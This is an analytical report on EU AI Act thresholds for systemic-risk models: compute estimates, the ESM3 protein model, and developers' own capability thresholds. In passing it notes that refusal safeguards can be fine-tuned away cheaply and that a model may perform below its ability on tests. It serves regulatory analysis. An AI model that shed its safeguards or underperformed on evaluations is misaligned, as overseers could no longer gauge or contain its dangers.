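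The argument for a moving standard is reasonable, but only when the better model is as easy to misuse as the older one. Criminals who can already use the better model may then get little extra help from the older one, and defenders may have adapted to what the older one can do. But if anyone can download the older model and remove its safeguards, while the newer one runs only on its developer's servers with strong filters, the older model could be more dangerous despite being less capable. A fixed floor for each dangerous capability would handle this case better than a comparison with the most capable model.

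### Training compute as a proxy

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, just below the threshold for general-purpose models. A model with 100 billion parameters would pass 10²⁵ FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens.

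Developers can also estimate compute from the time their chips spent on training. In another of the Commission's examples, a model with only 1 billion parameters used 370,000 hours of chip time, or 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula would give the same figure only if the model had trained on about 108 trillion tokens. Unless it used roughly that much data, the two methods give very different estimates, which could matter to a developer near a threshold.

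Compute predicts general ability fairly well when developers use similar methods. More compute usually reduces a language model's average error in predicting text, and models that predict text better tend to do better on many tasks. But a developer can also waste compute. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind compared two of the company's models, Gopher and Chinchilla:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute by the formula | Score on MMLU |
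|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.5% |

Chinchilla did much better with only slightly more compute, because DeepMind trained it on more text instead of making it larger. Compute is probably an even weaker guide to a tendency such as cheating, or to a specific dangerous skill, which can depend on a small part of the training data.

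The compute needed to reach a given level of performance also falls over time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, for language models, it had halved about every eight months. If that rate has continued since the Act entered into force in August 2024, a developer could now match the capability of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP at that time by using about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is far below the threshold.

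The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes compute as one of several relevant approximations of capability and 10²⁵ as an initial threshold, which should change with better algorithms and hardware. It doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Act's relative definition favours raising it as leading developers train with more compute, so that it still picks out the most advanced models. Concern about weapons favours lowering it, because more efficient training would otherwise let models above a fixed level of danger fall below the threshold. The July 2026 text of Article 51 still set it at 10²⁵.

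The official count also leaves out computation at run time. It covers activities that improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Users can get better results from the same model, without adding to its training compute, by letting it reason for longer or try repeatedly. If a model solves a problem on 5 per cent of independent attempts, it has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Repeated attempts help a user who can recognise the right answer, such as a hacker who can check whether an attack works.

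Small changes to a model can matter as much as large ones. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model trained with 10²⁵. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of that. The Commission's guidelines are stricter about smaller versions from the original developer. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that these still count as general-purpose if the larger model they came from did.

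Despite these weaknesses, compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before the model exists, whereas a capability test needs a finished model. Testers may also miss a skill because they used poor prompts or the model performed below its ability. Compute doesn't depend on how the model will be used, and investigators could check an estimate against the developer's chips and electricity bills. Small developers can also tell immediately that they are far below the threshold.

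This makes compute useful as a first filter for deciding which developers must run capability tests, as long as it doesn't replace the tests. If the filter flags a harmless model, the developer has to notify the Commission and may run some unnecessary tests. But if it misses a dangerous one, Article 55 doesn't require any tests unless the Commission finds the model and designates it. This difference is a good reason to set the threshold low and make the classification easy to rebut.

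### A biology model outside the class

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, the model fills in the rest. Researchers can download the smallest version, but the two larger ones are available only through the developer's service, which has safety filters. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3 could help someone develop a biological weapon but falls outside the systemic-risk class.

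Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing and building an agent. These judgements are subjective and rest on the model's documentation, not on experiments. They also acknowledge that their seven steps simplify obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection. Some researchers they cite think that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. The evidence is too weak to show that ESM3 is dangerous, but it supports testing the model, as Article 55 would require.

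Article 55 doesn't apply to ESM3, because a systemic-risk model must first be a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model normally generates language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 works with proteins. The guidelines also list models of "physical systems" as an example of what is out of scope. Yet Annex XIII includes biological sequences among the inputs and outputs that the Commission should consider when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. The guidelines therefore exclude most biology models before that criterion can be applied.

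The Act's own definition is more open, since it requires a "wide range of distinct tasks" without specifying whether they can all be in one field. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) counts a model limited to biology as general-purpose if it has broad uses there. Three of its researchers also worked on the ESM3 paper, so it isn't independent support.

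Qureshi and colleagues seem to give the wrong training compute for the smallest version, which affects the remedy. They report 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, but the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹. The published figure probably belongs to the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, for which the formula gives 4.5 × 10²³. The downloadable model would then be below even the 10²³ threshold.

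Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies:

- designate ESM3 under a broader reading of "general-purpose"
- revise the guidelines to drop or relax the language condition
- amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a model that isn't general-purpose
- use other laws, such as export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses

They prefer to combine designation with revised guidelines. If the compute figure is an error, dropping only the language condition would bring in the largest version but not the one that anyone can run without filters. The Commission would also need a way to test generality within a field without relying on compute. An amendment would be the most reliable solution, but it could take years.

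### Developers' own capability thresholds

Leading developers set their own thresholds, based on specific dangerous capabilities instead of compute. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" threshold, for models that could open new ones.

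OpenAI first runs automated tests that are easy to repeat often. If the results suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold, specialists investigate further, for instance by having experts try to misuse it. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI uses the automated tests to decide when a closer investigation is needed, much as the AI Act uses training compute, but the tests measure dangerous skills more directly than compute does.

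OpenAI's thresholds also don't move when a competitor releases a better model. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Because that baseline is fixed, a model that crosses the threshold stays above it. But OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can revise the framework.

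Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, and it applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the document companies file with US regulators before selling shares, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

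A threshold based on expectations can take effect before any harm occurs, which is useful if a company needs months to prepare safeguards. The AI Act similarly requires notification before a model has finished training. But outsiders can check planned compute use much more easily than a forecast of how fast research will progress. Another company with the same evidence could forecast slower progress and conclude that it had not met its threshold. Anthropic's statement is therefore better evidence of what the company expects than of what its models can do, and a prediction of rapid progress may also have appealed to investors.

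AI can speed up a developer's research before the public has access to the model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases publicly. For example, it could apply if a company uses a model internally in a process essential to a product it sells in the EU. The AI Office seems to be following the subject. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Office presented a review of technological developments, including the automation of AI research, to the Act's Advisory Forum.

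### Using both kinds of tier

The firm's two tools could each run on a model above or below the compute threshold. Once the high-risk rules apply, the combinations will require different tests:

| | Systemic-risk model | Other general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Screening applicants | The developer tests the model, and the firm tests the tool | The firm tests the tool |
| Searching documents | The developer tests the model | The Act requires no safety tests |

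The top left combination covers the most, and under it each test is run by whoever is better placed to run it. Good results in one regime can't make up for bad results in the other, so each regime sets a separate minimum.

The bottom right combination has the largest gap. A small, efficient model could search medical notes without the Act requiring anyone to test its privacy or security. If the firm chose such a model to save money, it would also lose the developer's tests. Rating each property separately, as the Fraunhofer catalog does, would fill most of the gap.

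In the top left, both the developer and the firm have to test resistance to manipulation, keep documentation and report serious incidents. It makes sense for the firm to repeat the manipulation tests on the finished tool, but it may also have to repeat basic attacks on the model itself, which is wasteful. Developers send their evaluations to the AI Office, which must keep trade secrets confidential, but they don't have to include the results of the Article 55 evaluations in the documentation they must give companies that build on their models. Giving those companies a standard summary of the results would save them work without revealing how to misuse the model.

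The firm can't rely on the developer for tests that concern individual applicants. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out that models with similar overall accuracy can reach different decisions about the same person. They argue that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole data sets. Their method trains several comparable models and measures how often they disagree about each person. The firm can't retrain a general-purpose model, but it could run the same applications through other models of similar accuracy and have a recruiter read those on which the models disagree.

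The two sets of duties also start at different times. Developers of new systemic-risk models already have to test them, and those with models from before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The high-risk rules for screening tools start four months later. Until then, the Act requires the developer of a new systemic-risk model to test whether it could help build a weapon, but doesn't require an employer to test how accurately a tool built on that model ranks applicants.
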